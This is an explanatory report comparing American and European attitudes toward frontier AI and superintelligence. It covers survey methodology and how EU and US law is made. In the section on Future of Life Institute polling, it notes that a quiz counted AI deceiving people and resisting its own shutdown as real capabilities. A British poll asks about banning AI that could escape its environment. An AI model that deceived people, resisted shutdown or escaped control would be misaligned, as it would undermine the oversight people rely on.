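# American and European attitudes toward frontier AI, and their effect on regulation

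## What is being compared, and why is the comparison puzzling?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the effort to build more capable ones. Familiar examples are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. In both the United States and Europe, pollsters have asked people about AI for several years and governments have written rules for it. The European Union has a comprehensive law, the AI Act, while the United States has nothing as broad. Yet in recent surveys, Americans report more worry about AI than most continental Europeans do. This is hard to reconcile with the common explanation that the laws differ because Europeans are cautious by temperament and Americans are adventurous.

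Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The first definition will probably make people think of jobs, and the second may make them think of losing control, so the results of a poll on AGI depend partly on the definition it uses. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

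Most of the Western companies that say they are trying to build such systems are American. OpenAI, whose charter commits it to attempting AGI directly, and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it was pursuing superintelligence, is based in Menlo Park, California. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google, an American company. Mistral of Paris, the best-known developer in continental Europe, makes general-purpose models on a smaller scale. Europeans who give an opinion on frontier AI are therefore mostly judging a foreign industry.

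The term "Europe" also needs care. The EU has 27 member states, and the United Kingdom, which left in 2020, has no part in making the AI Act. Averages for "Europeans" can also hide large differences between people living under the same AI law, such as Greeks and Germans.

### Three meanings of "culture"

People who say that Europeans regulate AI because of their culture may mean one of three things by "culture". They may mean attitudes, which are people's evaluations of a particular thing, such as AI, as measured by survey questions. Attitudes can shift within months. They may mean cultural values, which are broad, lasting preferences, shared within a group, about how to live or organize society. Or they may mean the habits of governments and legal systems, such as whether officials tend to write rules before a product goes on sale or leave the courts to deal with harm afterwards. Lawyers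 and civil servants pass these habits on to their successors, so the habits can outlast the public mood that produced them.

A country's cultural values don't always predict its attitudes toward AI, as the United States shows. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, scored countries on uncertainty avoidance, meaning how far people feel threatened by ambiguous situations. The American score is fairly low, which would suggest that Americans are comfortable with a strange new technology. Yet *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), which reports a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, places the United States among the countries where concern was most common. The two measurements can both be right, because Hofstede based his score on questions about stress and rules at work, and answers to those may not carry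 over to feelings about chatbots. Inferring a country's attitudes from its values, or its laws from either, therefore requires further evidence.

### How to read a poll across countries

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) points out that "AI" covers many different things, and that surveys have variously asked about chatbots, driverless cars, algorithms, robots and AI in general. Pew's main question concerns the increased use of AI in daily life. A person can welcome a translation app and dread superintelligence, and answers to Pew's question will not distinguish between those feelings.

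A poll can represent a country only if its respondents resemble the population, and the surest way to achieve this is a probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. In Europe, Pew Research Center dials random landline and mobile numbers. In the United States, it writes to random postal addresses and recruits people into a panel that answers surveys regularly. Statisticians then weight the answers so that groups who responded too rarely count for more. Cheaper polls rely on volunteers who sign up online. Of 112 AI surveys that Dreksler and colleagues examined for recruitment, only 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited online without any quotas or adjustments. Pew avoids volunteer panels for its international work, partly because there is no established way to gauge their accuracy across countries. But Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* reports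 a cumulative response rate of only 3% for the American panel, counting refusals at recruitment and later dropouts, so the American results depend heavily on the weighting.

Even a perfect sample would miss the true figure by some amount through luck. The margin of error describes that luck. For a simple random sample of *n* people, and a share *p* who give some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is:

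1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 1,000 people and *p* at one half, the formula gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. The 95% means that if pollsters drew the sample many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true share. Real samples have larger margins than the formula gives, because weighting counts some respondents more than others. With roughly 1,000 interviews in each country, Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025) reports margins of 3.6 points in Germany, 4.0 in France, 4.1 in the United Kingdom and 4.6 in Italy. The American survey on concern had 5,023 respondents and a margin of 1.6 points.

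The difference between two countries' results is less certain than either result alone. Its margin of error is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, which is about 5.4 points for France and Germany and 3.9 for Germany and the United States. A four-point gap between the French and the Germans may therefore be due to chance.

Headlines about "Europe" are often based on a median, the middle value when the national percentages are put in order. Among the nine EU members covered in the 2025 survey, the share of people who had heard or read a lot about AI ranged from 30% in Spain to 52% in France, and the median was Italy's 45%. That figure does not measure the share of EU citizens who had heard a lot, because it gives Greece the same weight as Germany, which has about eight times the population. It also doesn't show the 22-point spread between countries.

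A summary of opinion in a single country can also leave out the people in the middle. Dreksler and colleagues cite an official British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal. Reporting only that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one would be accurate but would omit the largest group.

Translation can change a survey question without anyone noticing. Pew Research Center's *How we translate survey questions to be fielded around the world* (2022) describes a survey in India that was meant to ask whether people's children read scripture. The first Hindi version referred specifically to Hindu scripture, although Muslims and Christians would hear the question too. A second firm, which checks the translations line by line, caught the mistake. The older safeguard, translating the text back into English, misses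 some errors of this kind. For example, a French translator who rendered "concerned" as *concerné* would be asking whether people feel affected by AI rather than worried about it. A second translator might well turn *concerné* back into "concerned", so the error would not show up in the English text.

The wording of the English original matters just as much. In a January 2003 example from Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question included the possibility of thousands of American military casualties. Polls on AI policy deserve equal suspicion whether they first mention human extinction or cures for cancer.

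The most awkward problem for a transatlantic comparison may be that Pew interviewed its European respondents by phone, while 4,842 of the 5,023 Americans answered the questions about concern online. In a 2014 experiment, Pew randomly assigned 3,003 members of its American panel to answer the same 60 questions by phone or on the web. Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) reports that the two groups' answers differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points, and by as much as 18. Phone respondents often gave more positive answers. For example, 62% of them were very satisfied with their family life, against 44% of web respondents. Web respondents also gave politicians far more "very unfavorable" ratings, and phone respondents more often chose the middle of a rating scale.

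None of the 60 questions in Pew's experiment concerned AI, so it can't be used to correct the AI results, but it does suggest the direction the error might take. If people sound more cheerful or more moderate by phone, Europeans will look calmer about AI than they would have online, and the contrast with Americans will look too large. *Differences in response characteristics between telephone- and web-survey modes* (Kimova, Hagan and colleagues, 2024) compared phone and web versions of a Pew questionnaire in the United Kingdom, France and Germany. It found that the quality of the answers hardly differed, but that some of the attitudes people expressed differed greatly. It is reasonable to distrust a transatlantic gap of five or six points between phone and web surveys, but to take a gap of twenty points seriously, since it would exceed any difference in Pew's experiment.

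Some people also tend to agree with a survey statement whatever its content. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), tested this with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China, each worded in two opposite ways. For example, some respondents judged the claim that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others the claim that he had not. If people responded only to the content, both versions would give the same estimate of how many believed the claim. On most questions the estimates differed, and in the worst cases the bias inflated the estimate by 40 or 50 percentage points.

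Hill and Roberts discuss one explanation for why people tend to agree with survey statements, which is that they don't know how to respond. A fair number of people asked about superintelligence must be in that position, yet only 11% of the AI survey questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used offer "I don't know" as an answer. People are more likely to agree when an interviewer asks the questions, so this bias may affect European phone polls more than American web polls. Questions that make people choose between alternatives, such as being more concerned or more excited, are less prone to it than statements to agree with.

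### How the EU and the United States make law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, amend the proposal and must agree on one text. A regulation, such as the AI Act, then binds every member state without further national legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models among other changes, and the final text appeared in July 2024, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Parliament and the Council amended the law in 2026, and the last of its rules will apply from August 2028.

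In the United States, a bill becomes law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it. If the president vetoes it, Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a minority can block them. A president can act alone by executive order, but such an order mainly directs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. The fifty states also pass their own laws, which Congress can override or block with federal law on the same subject. This is called preemption.

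### The puzzle, and the routes from attitude to law

The public that is more worried about AI does not have the stricter law. This is surprising only if one expects law to follow public opinion, as many people understandably do in a democracy. Political scientists use the term "responsiveness" for the degree to which policy changes when public opinion changes.

Timing may explain some of the oddity. Pew Research Center recorded a marked rise in American concern between 2021, the year of the Commission's proposal, and June 2026. Worry that arose after the proposal cannot have shaped it, and American legislators may not have caught up with the public. Regulation could also influence attitudes, if Europeans feel calmer because they believe that someone is regulating the technology. A single poll cannot settle this because it measures everything at one moment. Even people who fear AI may see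 little point in new rules if they distrust the government.

Attitudes could most obviously affect law through elections, but only if the issue is salient, meaning that it matters to people relative to other issues when they vote. A large majority can hold a view in a poll while almost nobody votes on the basis of it. Officials may also share the public's values, having grown up in the same society, and write them into law without being pressed to. This second route is hard to study because it leaves no trace in election results and looks much like legal habit.

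Organized groups such as companies, trade unions, consumer associations and digital-rights campaigners bring some opinions to legislators but not others, and a small group that cares a great deal can outweigh a majority that cares a little. Public reaction to events is less predictable. An accident, a scandal or a startling product can turn vague unease into pressure within weeks, and the effect then depends largely on whether a bill is open for amendment. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the Commission had proposed the AI Act but before Parliament and the Council had agreed on its final text.

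## Are Americans or Europeans more worried about AI?

Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries is the best place to start because Pew asked random samples of Americans and Europeans nearly the same question. It asked how, overall, "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel", and people could answer more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Poushter and colleagues report that Pew interviewed 28,333 people outside the United States from January to April 2025 and surveyed Americans in June. The table gives their percentages for the United States, the United Kingdom and the nine EU members they covered. The last two columns show the percentages of younger and older adults who were more concerned than excited.

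| Country | More concerned | Equally | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–34 | More concerned, ages 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 54 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 34 | 58 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 18 | 59 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 31 | 46 |
| Spain | 39 | 38 | 19 | 24 | 45 |
| Poland | 37 | 42 | 15 | 24 | 44 |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 | 25 | 42 |
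| Netherlands | 34 | 48 | 16 | 26 | 41 |
| Hungary | 33 | 47 | 18 | 23 | 40 |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 20 | 35 |

Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 39% of Britons and a median of 35% across the nine EU members surveyed. Weighting the nine countries by population gives about 37%, so the choice of average makes little difference.

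Within the EU, the share of people mainly concerned about AI ranged from 29% in Germany to 50% in Italy. This 21-point difference is larger than the gap between the EU median and the United States. Italians were as likely as Americans to be mainly concerned, and Greeks almost as likely. The claim that Europeans are less worried than Americans therefore fits Germany and Sweden well and France, the Netherlands, Hungary and Poland fairly well, but it is wrong about Italy. Because of this variation, attributing the AI Act to "the European attitude" requires specifying which Europeans held that attitude.

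In all nine EU countries surveyed, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited, and even in Sweden only 22% were mainly excited. The less concerned countries mostly had more people who were equally concerned and excited. In Germany, the share who were mainly concerned was 21 points lower than in the United States. About two thirds of that difference comes from Germany's larger share of people who were equally concerned and excited, and the rest from its larger share who were mainly excited.

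The gap between Americans and Europeans is widest among the young. Among people under 35, 47% of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with a median of 24% across the nine EU members. Among people aged 50 and over, the figures were 54% and 42%. Greece's average is high because of its older people, who were more worried than older Americans. Young Greeks were the least worried group in the table. Older people in Greece, Italy, France, Poland and Hungary were less likely to answer the question, so the exact size of the age gap in those countries is uncertain.

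Most disagreement about AI is between people in the same country. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyzed answers from 29 countries about AI taking jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes. Americans worried more than average about jobs and driverless cars but were close to average on surgery.

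Nationality can account for only 5% of the variance in people's answers even when the gap between countries is large. In the United States, 50% of people are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 29% in Germany. If the two countries were the same size, the combined share, *p*, would be 0.395, and the total variance of a yes-or-no answer would be *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.239. Each country lies 0.105 from the combined share, so the variance between them would be 0.105², or about 0.011, which is just under 5% of the total. A 21-point gap can make a real difference to a country's politics even though knowing whether someone is German or American barely helps predict what they think.

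### Do other polls find the same gap?

Pew surveyed Europeans by phone and Americans online, which could explain some of the 15-point gap, and conceivably all of it. In its American questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2026) randomizes the order of the first two answers but always puts "equally concerned and excited" last. People who hear a list over the phone tend to choose the last item, so if the European interviewers kept the same order, the phone survey may have inflated the share of Europeans who gave that answer.

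A poll that uses the same method in every country is a useful check, even if its sample is worse. YouGov, a British company that polls members of its own online panels, surveyed nine Western countries in August 2025. In Britain and the United States, 38 to 39% of people had an unfavorable view of AI and 25% had a favorable one. In Spain, 21% had an unfavorable view and 37% had a favorable one. In the four English-speaking countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia), 31 to 36% expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, compared with 14 to 27% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Since the gap appears even when everyone answers online, telephone interviews probably did not create it, though they may have enlarged it.

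In 2026, the polling company Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven continental European countries, and also found Americans more negative about AI than continental Europeans. According to the political magazine Social Europe, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons considered AI's effects on society already negative, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. Pew's survey found the same 15-point gap between Americans and continental Europeans, though the question and the set of countries were different. The match is partly luck, but it makes a large error in either survey less likely.

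Mandate also found that many people on the continent gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know: 45% in Hungary and Italy, 44% in France, 43% in Poland and 41% in Germany. The Social Europe article, which urges the European left not to import an American culture war over AI, concludes that people in these countries haven't made up their minds. That may be right, but the figures don't separate undecided people from those who gave a neutral answer because they think the good and the bad roughly balance.

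How worried Britain appears depends on the poll. In Pew's 2025 survey, it was 4 points above the EU median, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 11 points below the United States. YouGov and Mandate both place it close to the United States. Perhaps British people expressed less worry to Pew's phone interviewers than they would have online. If so, the true gap between Americans and continental Europeans would also be somewhat smaller than 15 points, because Pew phoned the French and the Germans too.

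The surveys disagree about Italy. It tied with the United States in Pew's survey, but YouGov found Italians fairly positive, with slightly more seeing a good effect on job security than a bad one. Online panels like YouGov's tend to miss people who are seldom online, and those people worry more. In Greece, Poushter and colleagues found that 52% of those who were not online "almost constantly" were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those who were. A majority of older Italians were mainly concerned, and probably either few of them join online panels or those who do differ from others their age. Pew's random phone sample is therefore probably the better guide to Italy as a whole.

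France can look as worried as the United States when the survey question is different. YouGov asked people in 17 markets how they felt about AI's growing role in everyday life over the next decade, and 27% of the French, 26% of Americans and 25% of Britons answered "concerned". Another 30% of the French and 33% of Poles answered "cautious". Pew's question has no option for mild unease, so cautious people in France or Poland may well choose the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". Some of the continental Europeans who look relaxed in Pew's data are therefore probably wary.

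### What did Pew find in 2026?

Pew extended the survey to 37 countries in 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern had grown in some places and was especially widespread in high-income countries. Concern was highest in Australia (53%), the United States (52%), Brazil (52%) and Canada (50%), according to *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (АПН, 2026), a Russian news agency's summary of Pew's results. No European country was in the top four, although Italy had tied with the United States for first place a year earlier.

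Americans and Europeans differ less on jobs. In the United States, 71% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, as did 68% of Greeks, 61% of Britons and 60% of the French. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) points out that Americans were the third most pessimistic of the 37 publics. But expecting job losses is a poor measure of overall worry about AI. South Koreans were even more likely than Americans to expect job losses, at 76%, yet more of them were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned.

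### Why do some polls look more cheerful?

A week after Pew's report, the polling company Gallup published results that seemed to contradict it. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of them. In 25 countries, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but majorities expected a positive effect on their country in only 18.

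Diego-Rosell also reports high levels of worry in Western countries, so the conflict with Pew is smaller than the headlines suggest. Gallup named this Western worry the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Many countries worldwide can be optimistic while Americans and many Europeans remain gloomy.

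Leaving out people who are unaware of AI may also raise the optimistic share. In many countries, Pew found that people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited. The effect should be largest in poorer countries. In 2025, 49% of Kenyans had heard nothing at all about AI, compared with 5% of Americans and between 4% and 17% of people in the nine EU members. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes the difficulty of writing questions for more than 140 countries, since a question that is clear in one may confuse people in another. Gallup's partner in the project is Microsoft, which sells AI products, though that is not evidence that the questions were slanted.

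Poll results depend heavily on whether respondents are offered a middle answer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five American surveys, all with random samples. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. The negative shares are almost equal, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll.

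The two questions differ in other ways, so the middle answer may not explain all of this. Still, the most likely explanation is that many Americans favor AI only weakly and choose the middle answer when it is offered, while critics hold firmer views. Consistent with this, 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good" in a survey that Ipsos, a French polling company, conducted for two American news organizations. Gallup's American survey with Bentley University, which offered a middle answer, found only 9% positive about AI, though Gallup's global headline was about optimism.

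Roser's comparison also helps address the difference between phone and web surveys. Quinnipiac surveyed Americans by phone, as Pew did Europeans, and most of the Americans still had a negative view of AI. American pessimism is therefore not just a result of people answering online.

If a middle answer attracts mild supporters of AI, its effect should be greater in countries where more people choose it. A poll without a middle answer would probably find many more supporters in Germany and France than Pew's 15 to 17%. YouGov's results give some support to this. In its poll, 49% of Spaniards and 42% of Danes expected AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 25 to 28% in the English-speaking countries.

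Ipsos also runs a yearly international survey, the AI Monitor, which asks about excitement and nervousness separately. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds the two almost equally common worldwide, and often in the same people. Someone who is both excited and nervous counts toward both Ipsos totals, but Pew would probably record that person once, as equally concerned and excited. A high Ipsos figure for nervousness therefore doesn't contradict a lower Pew figure for concern.

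Countries rank in a fairly similar order despite the change of method. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons more nervous and less excited than people in other countries, as Ipsos also found in 2025. When Ipsos asked Americans about AI's effect on society today, 35% called it negative, 10% called it positive, and most of the rest called it mixed. Of the 32 populations surveyed, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

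Economics Observatory, using earlier Ipsos polling from Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, finds that richer countries are consistently more pessimistic about AI, with the Netherlands, Switzerland and Norway among the most cautious alongside the United States. Yet only 34% of the Dutch were mainly concerned in Pew's survey. Ipsos asked whether AI would bring more benefits than drawbacks, so the Dutch may be unimpressed by AI rather than alarmed by it.

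### When did Americans sour on AI, and did Europeans follow?

Americans were once much more positive about AI. In a Gallup survey from early 2018, 79% said that it had so far had a positive effect on their lives, according to The Star's *Artificial intelligence sparks hope* (2018). Even then, 73% expected it to eliminate more jobs than it created, and 63% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor. Fear of job losses therefore predates chatbots, and it has changed less than Americans' goodwill toward AI. However, the 79% isn't directly comparable with Pew's figures, because Gallup asked about people's experience up to that point.

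Pew's yearly question gives a more consistent record. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* puts the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited at 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. The share who were mainly excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2023, and was 9% in 2026. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was becoming widely known, which suggests but doesn't prove a connection. Roser notes that Pew's 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, so a few points of the change since 2021 could come from the wording.

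The national figure has been flat since 2023 partly because different age groups moved in opposite directions. Among Americans aged 50 to 64, the share who were mainly concerned fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, while among those under 30 it rose from 42% to 55%. The under-30s have moved most since 2021, by 24 points, compared with 16 points for people aged 65 and over. Results for a single age group have larger margins of error, about 4 points for the under-30s in 2025, so their 8-point rise in the last year is only a little more than chance might produce, but their rise since 2021 is far too large to be due to chance.

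Democrats have also overtaken Republicans as the more worried party. In 2023, 59% of Republicans were mainly concerned about AI. By June 2025, Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were, and Roser reports figures of 49% and 56% a year later. The Democratic rise has roughly offset the Republican fall, which is another reason the national figure has barely moved. In Mandate's survey, too, progressive voters in the United States and Britain were especially likely to call AI harmful, with shares as high as 57%, while positive and neutral answers were more common among comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain.

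In many countries, women are more worried than men about AI. Mandate found men more positive about it in all nine countries it surveyed, and in Pew's 2025 survey 47% of British women were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of men. Each result comes from a single survey, so neither can show whether women's or men's views have changed more.

Americans' answers to Pew's general question have stayed stable, but their views of AI have become more negative in other ways. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports on a survey of 5,273 adults that Pew conducted in October. More Americans than before were worried that AI was moving too fast, and expectations about its effects on schools and the environment had become much more negative, mainly because of young adults. The general question can miss these changes because someone who was already more concerned than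 excited in 2023 can become far more worried without changing their answer.

There is less evidence about how attitudes have changed in Europe. Pew's comparable European figures begin in 2025, so they can't show whether Europeans also became more negative about AI after ChatGPT appeared. According to АПН's summary of the 2026 results, the recent growth in concern came mainly from young people, and Poland and Sweden were among the countries where this was most noticeable. In both, only 24% of adults under 35 had been mainly concerned in 2025, about half the American share. Young Poles and Swedes thus appear to be moving in the same direction as young Americans, but they started out much less concerned.

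## What do the two publics think of building AGI or superintelligence?

A person's opinion of AI in general is only a rough guide to their opinion of AGI. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured both in a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 Americans. In place of AGI, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the median person does today, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. Support for developing AI and support for developing high-level machine intelligence had a correlation of 0.61, so people's views on developing AI accounted for about 37% of the variation in their views on developing high-level machine intelligence.

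In 2018, Americans had no settled view on developing high-level machine intelligence. While 31% supported it and 27% opposed it, 41% were neutral or didn't know. AI in general was more popular, with 41% in favor and 22% against. More people expected high-level machine intelligence to harm humanity in the long run (34%) than to benefit it (26%). The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028.

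### What do Americans want now?

The most detailed recent American poll on the subject comes from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit that organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarizes the survey of 2,000 adults, conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, gives fuller results. The firm reached people by text message and through an online panel, so its stated margin of error of 2.2 points is probably too small.

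Respondents read descriptions of two technologies. "Expert-level AI" (roughly AGI) meant autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" (superintelligence) meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows the percentage of respondents who wanted each outcome.

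| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17 | 30 |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40 | 34 |
| A middle group that the pollster called "ambiguous" | 22 | 16 |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17 | 16 |

The remaining 4% in each column were presumably unsure. Opposition to superhuman AI was stronger mainly because more people thought nobody should ever build it. Support was nearly the same in both cases, at about a sixth of the public.

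The Future of Life Institute emphasizes that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but that figure includes only people who wanted companies to build the technology as quickly as possible. Another 11 or 12% were content with normal business processes, and arguably came closer to endorsing what companies do now. Bryson Gillette puts support for expert-level AI at just under one in ten in its summary but at 17% in its detailed results. Neither problem changes the overall finding, since even 17% is a small minority.

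Two thirds of respondents (67%) said that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Despite public opposition, two thirds expected companies to develop superhuman AI, and about half expected it within five years.

Opposition was most common among people who did well on a quiz about what AI can already do. Of the high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI either never or only once it was safe, compared with 49% of the low scorers. The quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, which gave an advantage to anyone who had been reading about the dangers of AI. The gap therefore doesn't show that people turn against superintelligence as they learn more about AI. But people who described themselves as advanced or expert were overrepresented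 among supporters of building superhuman AI under current conditions.

### Do majorities want to ban superintelligence?

ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 60% of the 2,344 British adults YouGov surveyed in January 2025 supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, paid for the poll. It released the results alongside a statement from 16 British lawmakers calling for laws on superintelligence, according to *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025).

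In the British survey, 60% would ban superintelligence, while only 30% of Americans said that nobody should ever develop it, but the difference probably comes from the answers each survey offered. The American survey let people say that they would accept superhuman AI once someone had shown it to be safe, and 34% chose that answer. When people with that opinion are asked only whether to prohibit smarter-than-human AI, they have to decide whether a ban is closer to their view than no ban. If they all chose the ban, American support would be 64%.

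PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63% of American voters in a 2023 poll wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. YouGov conducted that poll too, for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an American group that advocates strict regulation of AI. On similar questions, then, Britons and Americans are 3 points apart instead of 30.

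Poll results depend as much on how the question defines the technology as on the answers it offers. In 2024, the British research firm Public First asked people in the United Kingdom about a ban on new AI research. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 17% wanted a ban immediately, while 40% thought it a bad idea. About half were open to one at some point, a view that ControlAI's headline figure doesn't capture. In the same survey, 51% said trying to create superintelligence was a bad idea, and 21% said it was a good one. British people evidently distinguish between AI research and trying to surpass human intelligence, even though 40% said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to do the latter.

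Adding a specific danger to the question further raises support for a ban. In ControlAI's poll, 75% would prohibit AI that could break out of its environment, compared with 60% for AI that is smarter than humans.

Americans' answers about a delay vary in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute reports that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. A Public First poll for Politico in September 2026 found 48% in favor of a pause and 31% in favor of continuing development. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, which gives the most detailed breakdown of that poll, the option to pause included the reason that AI systems are already advanced enough, and the option to continue included the reason that AI can bring benefits. The Public First poll was the later of the two and was taken during a week of alarming news about AI, so its lower support for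 a pause is unlikely to mean that Americans had become less worried. More likely, some people who support a pause when they consider it alone change their minds when they also hear an argument for continuing.

### Can polls from advocacy groups be trusted?

The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute all want governments to restrict advanced AI, so polls showing public support are useful to them. These groups choose their poll questions and can withhold results they dislike. ControlAI's summary gives the share of people in favor of each ban but not the share against, so readers can't tell how many of the rest are opposed and how many are undecided.

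A sponsor can also influence answers through what respondents read first. The American respondents read that many AI researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. They rated a list of risks that included extinction and uncontrollable machines, but they also rated a list of benefits and read that supporters of the technology expect enormous gains. The descriptions were more balanced than one might expect from a group with the institute's aims, although the prospect of a sudden leap probably made some people more cautious.

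Some evidence suggests that such material has less effect than critics fear. Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned Americans to read different messages before asking them about military AI and cooperation with China. Neither a message about AI's threat to humanity nor a nationalist one made a detectable difference to their policy preferences. However, the experiment took place in 2018, and its questions were not about whether to build AGI.

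Polls backed by organizations with other interests offer a better check. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors wider use of AI, wrote the foreword to the British survey by Dupont and colleagues, yet the survey found that more than twice as many people opposed trying to create superintelligence as supported it. Sponsors can also draw very different conclusions about the same country. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,911 British adults, concludes that the public "isn't asking anyone to stop". That needn't contradict ControlAI's result, because a person can want AI in hospitals and schools and still oppose building AI smarter than humans.

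The advocacy polls are probably right that opponents of superintelligence outnumber supporters in both countries. Their percentages for a ban or a pause are less reliable, because question wording can change such figures by 15 points or more.

### How fast should AI develop, and does it matter who wins?

Far more Americans think AI is developing too fast than too slowly. In a poll published in October 2026 by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, 64% said too fast and 8% said too slowly. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News report on a September 2026 poll, finds that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

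British opinion looked milder in 2024. After considering the benefits and risks of advanced AI, 40% of respondents wanted to slow its development, 35% wanted to keep the same pace and 10% wanted to speed up, according to Dupont and colleagues. That survey and AP-NORC's were two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in between. Their questions also differed, and someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down, perhaps because they expect other countries to carry on.

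Many American politicians use the common argument that slowing down AI development could mean losing a race to China. Their voters feel less strongly about it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%), and people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30 (56% to 26%).

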